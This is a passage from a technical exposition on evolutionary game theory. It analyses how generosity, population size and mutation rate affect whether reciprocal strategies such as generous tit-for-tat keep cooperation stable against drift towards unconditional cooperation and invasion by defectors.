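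Peyton Young and Dean Foster had studied the same three strategies in *Cooperation in the Short and in the Long Run* (1991) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, small random shocks keep disturbing a large population. TFT can maintain cooperation for a long time, but the shocks allow ALLC to build up, and defection prevails in the long run.

*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) sets out details of the 2005 model that help to explain these different outcomes. Each pair plays a fixed number of rounds, usually ten, and players make no mistakes. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.1. TFT players may also lose points for having to remember their partner's last move.

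A TFT player who meets a defector loses out only in the first round and then defects too. Not counting the fee, the TFT player scores 9.1 points over ten rounds, compared with 10 for a defector who meets another defector. Two TFT players who meet score 30 each. TFT therefore starts to gain once it makes up about 5 per cent of the population, whereas GTFT needed 26 per cent in the example above.

Suppose that players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and that there is no fee. In a population of 100, a TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with a probability of about 4.6 per cent. An ALLC mutant takes over from TFT with a probability of only 1 per cent, so the population spends about 81 per cent of its time at TFT and 17 per cent at ALLD. TFT's share is 59 per cent with 10 players, 57 per cent with 1,000 and only about 0.02 per cent with 5,000. This agrees with Fudenberg and Imhof's result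 for a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players mostly cooperate if the population is neither too small nor too large.

TFT loses in very large populations because the first round lowers its payoff. A longer game makes that loss less important. If each pair plays 100 rounds instead of ten, TFT holds a population of 1,000 about 96 per cent of the time. Its share gets close to 100 per cent only when both the population and the number of rounds are large, and the population is not too large relative to the number of rounds.

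A fee for TFT works against this. It gives ALLC a steady payoff advantage over TFT, so in a large population the chance that an ALLC mutant takes over levels off at a fixed value that depends on the advantage, instead of falling as 1/N. TFT's chance of replacing ALLD keeps falling as the population grows, so TFT dominates only if the fee is small and the population is not too large.

### How generosity creates the barrier

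GTFT players lose more to defectors than TFT players do, because they keep forgiving them. In an infinitely repeated game, where a single round doesn't affect the average payoff, forgiveness is the only reason they lose anything to defectors. This loss is cq per round, so it is zero when q = 0.

A single TFT mutant in a defecting population then earns the same as the residents, and two TFT mutants already earn more. A general result in Fudenberg and Imhof shows that, in this case, the mutant's chance of taking over falls more slowly than 1/N as the population size N grows, though at least as fast as 1/√N. The population therefore moves from ALLD back to TFT more easily than it drifts from TFT to ALLC, and the relative difference widens as N grows.

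Varying q while keeping the rest of Tkadlec and colleagues' model fixed shows the effect of generosity. The table gives the share of time the population spends at ALLD when c = 0.7 and β = 10, assuming that reciprocators start by cooperating and nobody makes mistakes.

| Generosity (q) | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 58% | nearly 100% |
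| 0.05 | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Larger populations defect less when reciprocators are not generous, but with any generosity at all, sufficiently large populations defect almost all the time. At q = 0.01, this takes thousands of players. The 2005 result and the theorem about GTFT are compatible because they differ in how much reciprocators lose to defectors while reciprocators are still rare. The neutral step from reciprocators to ALLC has the same chance, 1/N, in every row of a column, so the whole difference between rows comes from the step from defectors back to reciprocators.

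### Mistakes take away the advantage

TFT does well in these calculations only because nobody makes mistakes. Even very rare mistakes let ALLC replace TFT by selection instead of drift, so these results don't show that players should stop forgiving.

Mistakes also make TFT slightly less likely to replace ALLD: with c = 0.7, β = 10 and N = 100, the chance falls from about 12 to 9 per cent. Together, these changes raise the share of time the population spends at ALLD from 7 to about 83 per cent. Generosity would prevent most of the losses from mistakes, but it also makes defection harder to replace.

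Baek and colleagues calculated the same kind of cycle for 100 players who made mistakes in one move out of a hundred, under fairly weak selection. A TFT mutant took over an ALLD population with a probability of 0.013, only slightly above the neutral value of 0.01. The population consisted of ALLD players 61.9 per cent of the time. The set of strategies also included anti-tit-for-tat, which cooperates only after the partner has defected. This strategy provided a longer route from ALLC back to ALLD, but removing it would change little.

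ALLD was the most common of the four strategies under both weak and strong selection. The paper explains this by counting how many mutants it takes to gain an advantage. A single ALLC player does better than the residents of a TFT population, and a single defector does better than the residents of an ALLC population. A lone TFT player among defectors has no advantage until there is a second TFT player to cooperate with.

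When the cost of cooperation was low, cooperation was more common if players could choose any reactive strategy than if they had only the four simple ones. Populations with strategies like GTFT resisted defectors for a long time and usually lost cooperation only after drifting towards ALLC. When the cost was high, cooperation was slightly more common with only the four simple strategies. At high cost, only a narrow range of reactive strategies can start cooperation among defectors, and a random mutant seldom falls within it. With just four strategies, TFT mutants appear often, so if one fails to spread, another soon appears.

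Drift towards ALLC is less of a problem for win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Among the 16 memory-1 strategies that don't randomise, Baek and colleagues found that every possible mutant had a fixation probability below 1/N in a WSLS population when the cost of cooperation was low. The population consisted of WSLS players 26.0 per cent of the time and ALLD players 10.9 per cent of the time. With strong selection and a low cost of cooperation, the figure for WSLS came close to 100 per cent.

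At a higher cost of cooperation the order reversed, with ALLD at 26.6 per cent and WSLS at 7.8 per cent. A WSLS player cooperates every other round against a steady defector, so the defector averages b/2 per round. This exceeds the b − c that cooperators earn with each other when c/b is above one half. Although WSLS avoids the neutral step to ALLC, defectors can then invade it directly.

### Removing strategies one at a time

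The calculations so far cover small sets of strategies, but reactive strategies can take any values of p and q between 0 and 1. Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak extended the method to such continuous sets in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity* (2010). In their process, everyone uses the same strategy until a mutant with a randomly drawn strategy appears. The mutant strategy either takes over, with its fixation probability, or dies out. Repeating this many times shows which strategies the population uses in the long run.

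Imhof and Nowak then ran "knock-out experiments", named after the genetics technique of switching off a gene to find out what it does. They removed particular kinds of strategies from the supply of mutants and measured how the level of cooperation changed. TFT was only a weak catalyst for cooperation, while ALLC was a strong catalyst for defection.

The difference fits the pattern in the smaller models. Slightly generous reciprocators can also start cooperation among defectors, so removing TFT eliminates only one of several ways for it to begin. ALLC is much more important to defectors. In the three-strategy example with N = 100, removing it reduces ALLD's share of the time from 99.95 per cent to practically nothing.

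Yet removing only ALLC from the full set of reactive strategies wouldn't save cooperation, because generosity can also drift past its limit in smaller steps. When the cost is more than half the benefit, Tkadlec and colleagues find no substantial cooperation with the full set in the rare-mutation limit.

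## How can mutation hold drift back?

Mutation slows the drift in two ways. It brings reciprocators back when they have become rare, and it keeps a few defectors around, against whom GTFT players earn more than unconditional cooperators (ALLC). Mutation also produces groups of reciprocators that can restore cooperation after a collapse, but these groups do not slow the drift.

### A supply of new reciprocators

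If everybody plays GTFT or ALLC and mutants are equally likely to choose either, the rarer strategy gains from mutation because more players switch to it than away from it. Neither strategy can hold the whole population permanently. Chance still moves their shares up and down, but in the long run each share averages one half at any mutation rate.

Reciprocators may fail to stop defectors even when they make up half the population. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, an even mixture usually defeats invading defectors at q = 0.1 but loses to them at q = 0.2. New reciprocators are therefore a weak safeguard on their own, especially since mutation also brings ALLC into populations that had none.

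### A few defectors turn drift into selection

The presence of defectors matters more. GTFT and ALLC players both earn 1 − c against each other and against their own kind. Against a defector, an ALLC player pays c in every round and gets nothing back, while a GTFT player pays c only in a share q of the rounds. If a share d of a player's partners are defectors, the average payoffs are

GTFT: (1 − d)(1 − c) − cqd

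ALLC: (1 − d)(1 − c) − cd

and the difference is

c(1 − q)d

in favour of GTFT. The benefit b drops out, because GTFT players gain only the cost they save by not helping defectors. McNamara and Leimar make the general point in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation* (2010): variation among partners makes it worth monitoring how they have behaved.

With c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, one defector among 100 players gives GTFT an advantage of 0.0064 per round over ALLC. At β = 10, an ALLC player who looks at a GTFT role model then switches with probability 0.516, while a GTFT player who looks at an ALLC role model switches with probability 0.484. This small bias adds up over many encounters. Without defectors, a single ALLC mutant has a 1 in 22 chance of spreading to 22 players, the point at which defectors start to gain. The chance would be about 1 in 47 if one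 defector were always present, and about 1 in 310 with three.

The advantage must outweigh anything that favours ALLC. One mistake per thousand moves gives a lone ALLC player an edge of about 0.002, so defectors must make up more than about 0.3 per cent of the population to outweigh it. Small changes in generosity are harder to prevent than a switch to ALLC. By the same calculation, a player with generosity q₁ earns c(q₂ − q₁)d more than one with a higher generosity q₂. Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.2 the difference is 0.07d, a ninth of the difference between q = 0.1 and ALLC.

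However, the protection grows as ALLC spreads, because defectors disappear more slowly when there are more ALLC players to exploit. With u = 0.01 and mutants equally likely to choose ALLD, GTFT or ALLC, defectors average about 0.4 per cent of a population that is otherwise all GTFT. When ALLC reaches 15 per cent, still too little for defectors to spread on their own, they average about 1.1 per cent, and GTFT's advantage has more than doubled.

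Mutation thus supplies both the ALLC players and the defectors that limit their numbers. Doubling a low mutation rate doubles the supply of both, so the balance between them hardly changes. In a population large enough for chance not to matter, ALLC settles at about 12 per cent in this example, well below the 22 per cent that defectors need. With c = 0.95 and q = 0.01, it settles at about 2 per cent, and defectors need 4. In smaller populations, chance keeps moving ALLC away from this balance, and the mutation rate needed to restore it depends on population size.

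### Ending periods of defection

With c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and N = 100, a lone GTFT player takes over a population of defectors only once in 225,000 attempts. Ten GTFT players together succeed about once in 400 attempts, and twenty about once in eight. Frequent mutation makes such groups more likely, because new GTFT players arrive before the earlier ones have disappeared.

This raises the average level of cooperation even if cooperative periods last no longer than before. To tell the two apart, Nowak measured how long simulated populations stayed in each state, with c/b = 0.95, β = 10 and memory-1 strategies. A cooperative period began when the cooperation rate rose above 90 per cent and ended when it fell below 70 per cent. A period of defection began when the rate fell below 10 per cent and ended when it rose above 30 per cent.

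At low mutation rates, defective spells lasted about 270,000 generations with 100 players and 80,000 with 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred. With 100 players, more mutation only shortened cooperative spells too. But with 1,000 players, a mutation rate of about 0.0003 lengthened cooperative spells to about 50,000 generations, about 2.5 times their length when mutation was rare. With 500 players, cooperative spells shortened and then lengthened again as mutation increased, but never quite regained the length they had when mutation was rare.

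So in the smallest population, at this very high cost, mutation helped only by ending defection sooner. Nowak attributes the longer periods of cooperation in the largest population to a diverse mix of strategies that slows the drift to ALLC. The payoff formula explains how a mix can do this, although the simulations did not measure defectors' contribution separately.

### Why three strategies are enough

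If the only strategies are ALLD and GTFT, reciprocators have no other cooperative strategy to drift towards. Tkadlec and colleagues simulated this case with c = 0.6 and N = 100 and found that cooperation changed in only one direction as the mutation rate rose. When q is low enough for GTFT to win under rare mutation, extra mutants just add defectors to an already cooperative population.

The pattern is quite different with ALLC as a third strategy. As the mutation rate falls from 1, cooperation drops towards zero, rises steeply, then drops again. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first drop the "valley" and the rise and second drop the "hump". Both appeared even when half of all mutants were defectors, and also with the full sets of reactive and memory-1 strategies.

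The valley occurs because mutation at high rates keeps supplying ALLC players for defectors to exploit. At intermediate rates, selection can remove most of the ALLD and ALLC players, which leaves mainly GTFT. At very low rates, defectors are absent for long periods, so GTFT and ALLC are neutral again and their frequencies change by drift. These three strategies are therefore enough to show the effect, though larger sets offer more ways to drift.

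### Why cooperators benefit more than defectors

Mutation disturbs defectors as well as cooperators, but it favors cooperators overall, mainly because small payoff differences matter most where there were none before. In a GTFT population with c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, a lone defector earns 0.2 less than the residents, and a few extra mutants hardly change that. GTFT and ALLC earn the same when no other strategies are present, so an advantage of less than 0.01 can decide which of them spreads.

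The barrier between ALLD and GTFT is also easier to cross towards GTFT. Selection favours GTFT once its share reaches about 26 per cent, but ALLD needs about 74 per cent, so a chance group of mutants is much more likely to carry GTFT past its threshold. If q is above (1 − c)/(1 + c), ALLD has the advantage instead.

Mutation can also hold back the upward drift in p that makes defectors with strategies (p, 0) vulnerable to cooperators. Cooperating more with a mutant who plays (p′, q′) raises a player's payoff only if p′ − q′ exceeds c, and this difference averages zero across mutants drawn uniformly from all reactive strategies. Random mutants therefore tend to push defectors back towards ALLD, just as they push cooperators away from ALLC. Cooperators benefit more because drift is their main weakness. A group of reciprocators can also invade ALLD directly, and mutation makes such groups more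 common.

Tkadlec and colleagues also consider an explanation borrowed from rock-paper-scissors games. If each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, helping one strategy can benefit the one that beats it. Extra ALLD mutants might favour GTFT in this way. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the effect, because GTFT doesn't simply beat ALLD and ALLC doesn't beat GTFT. Besides affecting payoffs, mutation changes which role models are available to copy.

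### What mutation costs

Mutants who defect take help without returning it, and those who respond at random set off retaliation. Both lower the average payoff even when cooperation is secure. Biologists call this kind of loss mutational load. Most random mutants also do worse in a cooperative population than the strategy they replaced.

More defectors always increase GTFT's advantage over ALLC, but continuing to add them is risky because GTFT players lose cq per round to each one, and the ALLC players who arrive by mutation give defectors still more. Above the error threshold, random strategies arrive faster than selection can remove them, and the population becomes a mixture that neither cooperates nor defects consistently. If every update is a mutation, reactive players cooperate exactly half the time on average, whatever the value of c, and players in the three-strategy example cooperate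 57 per cent of the time, but reciprocity plays no part in either result.

These harms affect small populations more. A few mutants who happen to arrive together make up several per cent of a population of 100. Reaching the same share of 10,000 players takes several hundred mutants, so the proportion of defectors stays much closer to its average in the larger population.

### Mutants and their descendants

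A useful way to test this account is to separate the direct effect of mutation, which comes from meeting mutants, from the indirect effect, which comes from meeting their descendants. Spichtig and Egas (2019) make this distinction in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?* They argue that the direct effect usually helps ALLD most, because defection is the best response to a mutant who acts at random.

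The same is true in the donation game. The table shows what each strategy earns on average from a fresh mutant when c = 0.7 and q = 0.1.

| Strategy | Mutants choose ALLD, GTFT or ALLC | Mutants choose any reactive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GTFT | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ALLC | −0.03 | −0.20 |

Mutants therefore help cooperation by putting GTFT ahead of ALLC, not by giving cooperation a higher payoff than defection. Only a share u of the population are fresh mutants, so these differences must be multiplied by u. At u = 0.01, ALLD gains at most 0.004 on GTFT, far too little to make up its shortfall of 0.2. GTFT gains 0.002 to 0.003 on ALLC, which is enough to put it ahead because their payoffs are otherwise equal.

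If this is right, variation should slow drift even when nobody inherits or copies it. Tkadlec and colleagues tested this by having players use a random reactive strategy with some fixed probability in each interaction, while imitators copied only a player's usual strategy. The valley and the hump appeared again, so the direct effect can raise cooperation by itself.

This kind of variation was weaker than ordinary mutation, however. In the three-strategy model with 100 players, it produced high cooperation at c/b = 0.6, but at 0.7 it never raised cooperation above one half. One likely reason is that random behaviour isn't inherited, so it can't build up the groups of reciprocators that end defection. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports a similar direct effect in a model based on reputation, where adding individuals who could only defect, whatever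 their genes, increased cooperation.

Spichtig and Egas themselves found much less support for cooperation. They simulated infinite populations playing a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. They included every strategy that doesn't randomise, which gave 128 strategies for three rounds and 32,768 for four, and mutants were equally likely to use any of them. ALLD either remained the most common strategy or lost its lead only periodically. In one three-round example, its share peaked at 92 per cent, and then a strategy that cooperates once and defects afterwards rose to 54 per cent.

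That strategy spread by exploiting players who defect at first but answer cooperation with cooperation, so Spichtig and Egas call the result "exploitative cooperation". This result does not contradict the findings for GTFT. In Spichtig and Egas's game, selection without mutation always leads to defection, so there is no stable cooperative population for mutants to protect.

### Games in which mutation helps differently

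In several other games, mutation makes cooperation advantageous when it otherwise wouldn't be. McNamara, Barta and Houston, in *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2004), studied pairs who know the maximum number of rounds and whose game ends after the first defection. Each player plans to defect in a particular round. If all plans are alike, defection spreads back to the first round, as in any game with a known end. When plans vary enough, a player who defects early misses further rounds of cooperation with some partners.

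The traveler's dilemma works in much the same way. Two players each name a number, for example from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each wants to name a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. But a player who names 2 can never earn more than 4, which is very little if others are naming numbers across the whole range.

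Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2022) found in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* that an infinite population without mutation ended up at the lowest number. When 70 per cent of offspring differed from their parents, the most common number was 96. In simulations with 100 players, high numbers required both frequent mutations and large changes. If mutation stopped in either version of this model, selection would bring the numbers down again. A GTFT population without mutation, however, keeps cooperating until drift makes it too lenient.

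The closest parallel to the drift problem is a model of punishment. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009), by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, examines groups that contribute to a common good, where some players give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't contribute. When participation is compulsory and mutation is rare, most players end up defecting. Moderate mutation rates can lead to high cooperation, because mutation keeps introducing punishers, who make defection less profitable.

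Once defectors have gone, punishers and ordinary cooperators behave identically, and their shares drift. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* describes temporary periods of this kind in finite populations. When defectors return, punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs, so punishers fall behind the cooperators who don't punish. GTFT players instead keep more of their payoff by withholding help, so a few defectors are enough to select for GTFT players but against punishers.

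## How high must the mutation rate be, and how does it depend on population size?

To counteract drift, a population of any size N needs roughly the same number of new mutants per generation, so the required mutation rate u is proportional to 1/N. The mutation rate at which mutation itself destroys cooperation hardly depends on N, so the range of useful rates widens as the population grows. No published theorem appears to establish this, and the argument for it gives only orders of magnitude. The argument uses the three-strategy model of Tkadlec and colleagues with b = 1, c = 0.7, q = 0.1 and β = 10, and assumes that players revise their strategies one at a time.

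### Mutation against drift

Leave defectors out at first, and suppose that mutants are equally likely to choose GTFT or ALLC. If i of the N players use ALLC, one update step raises that number with probability

(N − i)/(2N) × [(1 − u)i/(N − 1) + u]

and lowers it with probability

i/(2N) × [(1 − u)(N − i)/(N − 1) + u].

The terms with 1 − u come from imitation, which succeeds half the time between players with equal payoffs, and the other terms come from mutation. In the long run, the population must move from i to i + 1 as often as it moves back. In a large population this condition leads to a Beta distribution, in which the probability density of the ALLC share y is proportional to

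[y(1 − y)]^(Nu − 1).

When Nu is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density is highest at the two ends, so one strategy usually has nearly the whole population. At Nu = 1, every share is equally likely. When Nu is above 1, the density is highest in the middle. A neutral takeover lasts about 2N generations, and a player mutates once every 1/u generations on average, so at low Nu a takeover usually finishes before mutation interrupts it.

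The updating convention shifts the turning point slightly. In the formula, Nu becomes 4Nu/3 if all players imitate at once, and Nu/2 in the standard Moran process. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) gives the step probabilities for a nearly identical imitation process, which lead to the same distribution without selection. Mutants in that process always switch to the other strategy, so its mutation rate corresponds to half of u. Population geneticists use the same comparison for neutral genetic diversity. Lynch's *Evolution of the mutation rate* explains this diversity as the ratio of the rate at which mutation creates it to the rate at which drift removes it.

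In the example, defectors start to gain when ALLC exceeds 22 per cent, and they can take over when it exceeds about 74 per cent.

| Nu | Time with one strategy above 90% | Time with ALLC above 22% | Time with ALLC above 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 56% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 78% | 26% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 99.7% | 1% |

Mutation between the two cooperative strategies thus makes the most dangerous mixtures rare, but it also pulls ALLC's share of the population towards one half, which leaves the population almost always open to some invasion. To keep ALLC below 22 per cent, something has to favour GTFT.

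### Selection through defectors

A few defectors do this, so we need to know how many mutation maintains. Let m be the fraction of mutants who defect, here one third. New defectors then make up a share u × m of the population in each generation.

Selection removes them at a rate that depends on how badly they do. If GTFT has share x and ALLC has the rest, a rare defector earns less than the residents by

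Δ = b(1 − q)x − c.

Over one generation, each defector copies a resident with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). On average one resident also looks at that defector as a role model, and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). The difference between the two probabilities is tanh(βΔ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With x = 1, Δ is 0.2 and the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the defectors' number shrinks by 76 per cent of its value per generation. Supply and removal balance when the defectors' share is about

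d = um/tanh(βΔ/2).

This holds for both ways of updating, as long as u is small and Δ is clearly positive.

GTFT players then earn c(1 − q)d more per round than ALLC players. Whether this small advantage matters depends on N. If the advantage is constant, drift determines the outcome when N × β × advantage is well below 2. At 2, a single ALLC mutant takes over about a third as often as a neutral mutant would, and above 2 its chance falls exponentially. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) uses the same criterion for a similar imitation process, where drift can carry even harmful strategies to high frequency when the product of population size and selection strength is about 1.

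Setting N × β × c(1 − q)d equal to 2 and inserting the defectors' share gives the mutation rate at which selection starts to outweigh drift:

u ≈ 2 tanh(βΔ/2)/(Nβc(1 − q)m).

For N = 100 and x = 1, the numerator is 1.52 and the denominator is 210, so u is about 0.007. It is about 0.0007 for N = 1,000 and about 0.00007 for N = 10,000. If all players revise at once, drift is weaker and each figure is a quarter lower.

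The required mutation rate depends on 1/N because the condition amounts to an average of 2/(βc(1 − q)) defectors in the whole population, whatever its size. In the example this average is 0.32, or one defector present about a third of the time. In a larger population, each player meets that defector less often, so GTFT's advantage is smaller, but drift is weaker by the same factor. The same average number of defectors is therefore enough, and a larger population produces it at a proportionally lower mutation rate.

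While GTFT is common, a typical defector lineage lasts only a generation or two. ALLC's share takes far longer to drift noticeably, so it responds to the average number of defectors and is little affected by short-term fluctuations. This no longer holds close to the invasion point, where Δ approaches zero and defectors last longer.

### A stricter requirement

The formula so far asks when selection can stop ALLC from taking over the whole population, but defectors start to gain long before that. Selection has to act within the safe range below the invasion point, whose width is

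w = 1 − c/(b(1 − q)),

or 22 per cent in the example. Over a shorter distance the same advantage has less opportunity to accumulate, so the required rate must be divided by w. This raises it to about 0.03 for N = 100, 0.003 for N = 1,000 and 0.0003 for N = 10,000. At the first of these rates, a population of 100 contains between one and two defectors on average. An ALLC mutant's chance of spreading to 22 players then falls from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 70.

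More mutation also means more ALLC mutants, each of which is another chance for drift to succeed. If E stands for N × β × advantage × w, the number of times per generation that ALLC reaches the invasion point is roughly proportional to

E²/(exp(E) − 1).

One factor of E reflects the growing supply of ALLC mutants, and the rest is each mutant's chance of reaching the invasion point. The expression rises at first, peaks at E = 1.6 and then falls. Raising a very low mutation rate therefore makes cooperation less secure at first, and starts to make it more secure only once E passes 1.6. In the example, the stricter rates above correspond to E = 2, so the improvement starts at around four fifths of those rates. At five times the stricter rates, ALLC reaches the invasion point about 140 times less often than at the peak.

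This may explain why, in Nowak's simulations, more mutation could lengthen cooperative periods with 1,000 players but only shortened them with 100. Five times the stricter rate is 0.016 for 1,000 players, which a cooperative population can easily withstand, but 0.16 for 100 players, which is high enough to seriously damage cooperation.

The stricter rate also agrees reasonably well with Tkadlec and colleagues' calculations for these parameter values and 100 players. In those calculations, populations consist mostly of GTFT at mutation rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, and almost everyone defects at rates of 0.004 and below.

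### The upper limit

The same rules give an estimate of the error threshold. In a population so large that chance plays no part, each strategy's share settles where its gains and losses from mutation and imitation cancel. Solving these balance conditions for the example gives the following cooperative populations:

| u | GTFT | ALLC | ALLD | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 99% |
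| 0.05 | 84% | 12% | 4% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 10% | 26% | 59% |

ALLC's share hardly changes, and the damage comes from the defectors. At a mutation rate of about 0.22, the equilibrium with a GTFT majority disappears, and the population moves to one in which about two thirds defect. Cooperation has already lost much of its value by then, so the useful range of mutation rates ends well below 0.22.

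The population size N doesn't appear in this calculation. Each generation, mutation replaces a share u of the players and imitation corrects a share that depends on payoffs, and neither share depends on N. Population size matters only through chance, which lowers the practical limit somewhat when N is small.

The threshold depends on the game and on which mutants arise. At c = 0.3, for instance, cooperation declines gradually without collapsing at any point, because GTFT players earn the most even when all three strategies are equally common. If mutants use many different strategies, few of them are good reciprocators and the threshold can be much lower.

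### Where the rare-mutation limit stops applying

The results for very rare mutation assume that the population is uniform almost all the time. Researchers had often relied on a rule of thumb that the mutation rate must be far below 1/N². Wu and colleagues replaced it with a proof for two strategies. They measured the error of the rare-mutation method as half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of time a population spends in each state and the share the method predicts. The error ranges from 0, when the two sets of shares agree completely, to 1, when they do not overlap.

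They found that, for most games, the error stays below any chosen level if the mutation rate is below that level divided by a quantity that grows like N ln N. This bound allows higher mutation rates than 1/N² does, and it holds for any fixed selection intensity if the population is large enough. The bound makes sense because a successful mutant in such games needs on the order of N ln N single update steps to take over under selection. Wu and colleagues showed that the result also holds for other smooth imitation rules and for the Moran process.

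For GTFT and ALLC, which are neutral towards each other, the error is approximately the share of time in which both are present. Their formulas put it at

Nu × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

when mutants choose either strategy with equal probability. To keep it below 5 per cent, u must be at most about 0.0001 for N = 100, 0.000007 for N = 1,000 and 0.0000005 for N = 10,000.

Games in which each strategy does better when it is rare are an exception. Selection then keeps both strategies in the population, and the time until one disappears grows exponentially with N. For such games the mutation rate has to be below a quantity of order exp(−N)/√N, which is far too small to be practical except in tiny populations. If nobody makes mistakes, no pair among GTFT, ALLC and ALLD behaves this way. Mistakes make GTFT and ALLC a weak case, because each then earns slightly more than the other when rare.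 The payoff differences are so small that this should matter only in large populations.

### The window

Together, these estimates divide the possible mutation rates into ranges:

| N | Rare-mutation method accurate up to | Selection starts to outweigh drift | ALLC held within its safe range from | GTFT majority impossible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.000007 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
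| 10,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.00007 | 0.0003 | 0.22 |

The values in the last two columns differ by a factor of about 7 for 100 players, 70 for 1,000 and 700 for 10,000. At all three sizes, the rare-mutation method becomes inaccurate at mutation rates far below those needed to hold back drift. Its pessimistic results about GTFT are therefore correct within the method's range but have little bearing on populations with more frequent mutation.

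The lower limit should follow 1/N even if the factor in front of it is wrong. The pull of mutation on the ALLC share is proportional to u, and so is the selection against ALLC, because the number of defectors is proportional to u. The random changes that work against both have a variance proportional to 1/N. The balance among the three therefore depends on N and u only through their product Nu, at least while defectors are rare.

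Neither Tkadlec and colleagues nor Nowak derived a minimum mutation rate or fitted one to simulations at different population sizes. Tkadlec and colleagues proved results for the cases where almost no updates are mutations and where every update is one, and studied the rates in between numerically. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* reports a threshold in the rate of mistakes, not the mutation rate, in a model with TFT, ALLC and ALLD. Players inherit error rates, which mutate with a fixed probability of 1 in 10,000, and the share of TFT changes abruptly once the average error rate passes about 1 in 1,000.

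### Two reasons why the minimum may stop falling

Mistakes limit the 1/N rule to smaller populations. With one mistake per thousand moves, defectors must make up about 0.3 per cent of the population just to cancel ALLC's small advantage, which takes a mutation rate of about 0.006 whatever the population size. A population of 100 already needs a higher rate, 0.03, because of drift. Above about 500 players, drift alone would require less than 0.006, so the rate needed to cancel ALLC's advantage becomes the minimum. If mistakes are ten times rarer, that rate is ten times lower and exceeds what drift requires only above about 5,000 players.

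A large population may still keep cooperating below this rate. ALLC then spreads by selection, but defectors become more common as it does, and this can stop ALLC's spread before defectors start to gain. At u = 0.002, ALLC would settle at about 17 per cent, which leaves little margin below the 22 per cent at which defectors start to gain. With mistakes, the minimum mutation rate therefore depends on how much safety margin the population needs, and it no longer depends on N in a simple way.

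The second problem is that all these rates apply to a population that already cooperates. With q = 0.1, recovering cooperation after a collapse becomes harder as N grows. A lone GTFT player's chance of taking over 1,000 defectors is roughly exp(−91). At u = 0.003, mutation keeps only about three GTFT players among them when about 260 are needed, so the population would practically never recover.

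Less generous reciprocators can spread from a smaller share of the population. With q = 0.01, GTFT players lose so little to defectors that selection favours them once they reach about 2.4 per cent, or 24 players in 1,000. At the same mutation rate of 0.003, and with a third of mutants using this strategy, mutation alone would maintain about 26 of them, slightly more than the number needed. A large population can therefore benefit from its wider window only if mutation also supplies reciprocators who rarely forgive, even though more generous ones may replace them later.

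### When cooperation costs nearly as much as it gives

The requirement becomes harder to meet as c/b approaches 1, even though the first formula for the minimum gives a lower rate. With c = 0.95, q = 0.01 and N = 100, the formula gives 0.0013, compared with 0.007 at c = 0.7. At c = 0.95, defectors earn just 0.04 less than the residents, so selection removes them slowly and a small supply of new defectors keeps many in the population.

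But the same small difference means that ALLC needs to reach only 4 per cent for defectors to gain. Dividing by this narrower range brings the minimum back to about 0.03. The two effects cancel almost exactly. When βΔ is small, the stricter minimum simplifies to

u ≈ b/(Ncm),

which contains neither β nor the difference between b and c. At high cost, about three mutants per generation are needed in a population of any size.

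The upper limit changes with the cost. Selection against defectors is weak when they earn only slightly less than others, so a lower mutation rate is enough to overwhelm it. The next table gives the limit at β = 10, found in the same way as before, and its ratio to the stricter minimum, which shows how wide the window is.

| c/b | q | ALLC share at which defectors gain | Upper limit | Window, N = 100 | Window, N = 1,000 | Window, N = 10,000 |
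|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 22% | 0.22 | factor of 7 | factor of 70 | factor of 700 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.05 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 16 | factor of 160 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.8% | 0.01 | closed | factor of 3 | factor of 30 |

At c/b = 0.99, a population of 100 has no suitable mutation rate, because a single ALLC player makes up 1 per cent of it, more than the 0.8 per cent that defectors need. In larger populations the safe range covers more players, but it still spans only a factor of 3, which leaves little room for random fluctuations. In Nowak's simulations with memory-1 strategies, cooperation at this ratio failed below about 2,500 players.

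Nowak explains the difficulty through the payoffs of any two players who meet repeatedly. Their combined payoff, (b − c) times the sum of their cooperation rates, approaches zero as c approaches b. The difference between their payoffs, (b + c) times the difference in their cooperation rates, stays large and favours the player who cooperates less. So the benefit of belonging to a cooperative population disappears, but the gain from exploiting a cooperator remains. Selection intensity multiplies both quantities and can't change their ratio, so any compensation has to come from population size and the mutation rate.

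### An optimum rate for rescuing unconditional cooperators

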